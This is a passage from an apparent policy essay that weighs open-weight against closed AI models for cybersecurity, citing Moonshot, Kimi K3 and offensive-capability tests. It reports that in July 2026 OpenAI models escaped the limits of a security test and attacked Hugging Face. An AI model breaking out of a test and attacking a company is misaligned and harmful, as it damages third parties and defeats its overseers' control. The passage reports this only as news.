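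Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the limits of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, according to The Decoder. A defender who runs such a model locally doesn't have to send sensitive logs to another company.

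The case for containment is weak for older closed models. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, strict limits on hosts take away customers' independence and keep almost nothing from a determined attacker. The case is much stronger for the newest models, because a few months can be enough to repair the most exposed systems, and because a thief would get abilities that no published model has. A developer deciding when to relax its limits should compare dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on general scores. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, yet it never took full control of a target in a test where the best closed models did so about half the time.
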